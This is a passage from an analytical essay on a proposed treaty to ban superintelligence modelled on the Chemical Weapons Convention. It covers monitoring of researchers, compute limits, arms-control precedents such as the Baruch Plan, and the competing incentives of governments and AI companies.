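The draft's proposed checks therefore focus on people. The agency could interview researchers who used to work on restricted subjects, monitor their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in organisations that seem risky. The drafters quote David Luan, then head of an AI laboratory at Amazon, as saying in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing needed to develop a frontier model. If so few people matter, monitoring them might be feasible, although a treaty that tracked scientists' movements would intrude on them far more than the OPCW does on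 chemists.

The number of leading researchers may matter less as AI takes over more of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems. An agency that knew where every leading researcher lived could still miss a method discovered by a model running on an ordinary server.

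Limits on computing would hold back some AI research without any surveillance, because researchers have to test their ideas. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and developers use much of theirs for experiments. If Davidson is right that many techniques show their value only in large runs, a researcher confined to small runs might never notice them. But the draft allows any number of runs below 10^22 FLOP without a report, and some improvements would surely show up in those runs.

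Research controls are therefore important to the design but very hard to verify. Their wording is also too broad. A ban on making AI cheaper to use could cover an engineer who speeds up a hospital's scheduling software, even though that work brings nobody closer to superintelligence. A narrower rule against publishing or testing new ways to train large models would be easier to defend. It would also make the limits go out of date more slowly, and it would not need to prevent this completely.

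### What governments would give up

The politics of the Convention were unusually favourable. States had condemned the use of gas in 1925, almost seventy years before they opened the treaty for signature, and by the time they opened it many armies doubted that they needed gas. CNAS argues that the appeal of arms control depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with its military value. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but the states that have them have kept them because they are so useful.

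Gas did have some military value, however. CNAS points out that even the threat of it forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Most states gave it up because it caused suffering and they feared enemies would retaliate with gas. So governments can sometimes renounce a weapon that works, though the advantage they gave up was small compared with what superintelligence might offer.

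The commercial difference may be even larger. A plastics company loses no sales when its government bans sarin, and it can keep using phosgene if it files the right forms. An AI company's product is its next, more capable model. The draft would forbid new general models well below the level of those that companies already sell, so it would have powerful opponents in the countries whose agreement matters most.

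More encouragingly, CNAS also found that a technology is easier to ban before armies depend on it, and that complete bans have generally lasted longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. CNAS considers "no AI" much less clear than "no gas", because AI has so many uses and definitions. "No superintelligence" is narrower, although supporters of such a ban still disagree about what it should cover. CNAS also warns that a state could change its software after inspectors leave, and mentions limits on computing infrastructure as one response.

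Many critics reject arms-control analogies for AI altogether. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sets out the main objections. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon is a specific military device. AI is also harder to detect, private companies develop much of it, its future is hard to predict, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

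Hatz replies that a comparison between very different things can still be useful. It can supply concepts, help people avoid policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Even learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful. This is a good reason to study the Convention, but it does not show that a treaty copied from it would work.

Chemistry, like AI, has uses throughout the economy, and private companies do most of the work in both fields. The Convention is therefore a better precedent than nuclear treaties against objections based on those two features. The hardest objection to answer is the disagreement about danger. The Convention's negotiators already agreed that sarin kills people, but governments do not agree on whether superintelligence would kill everyone, obey its owner or prove impossible to build.

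That disagreement affects what each government would want from a treaty. A government that expected any superintelligence to destroy its own country would have a reason to stop even if its rivals carried on. A government that expected to control superintelligence might see a decisive advantage in building it, and would fear losing everything if a rival cheated. Inspections could reassure the second government only if they were good enough to catch a secret project in time.

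A treaty would also have to look fair. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. According to research Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. A country that was behind in AI could see a cap on new training much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, because the leaders would keep the models they had already built. The Convention avoided this problem by requiring every member to destroy its chemical weapons.

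Hatz also notes that the shock of the atomic bomb briefly made radical proposals respectable. Gas had a similar effect after the First World War. If supporters of a ban on superintelligence are right about the danger, they cannot wait for the same kind of proof, but a serious accident with a weaker system might change governments' minds.

AI developers already seem less united against limits than their commercial interests would suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki as saying that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the competitive disadvantage of publishing OpenAI's figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown, and on 30 November he announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. A company can make up six weeks fairly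 easily, but the draft treaty would stop it from training such a model at all.
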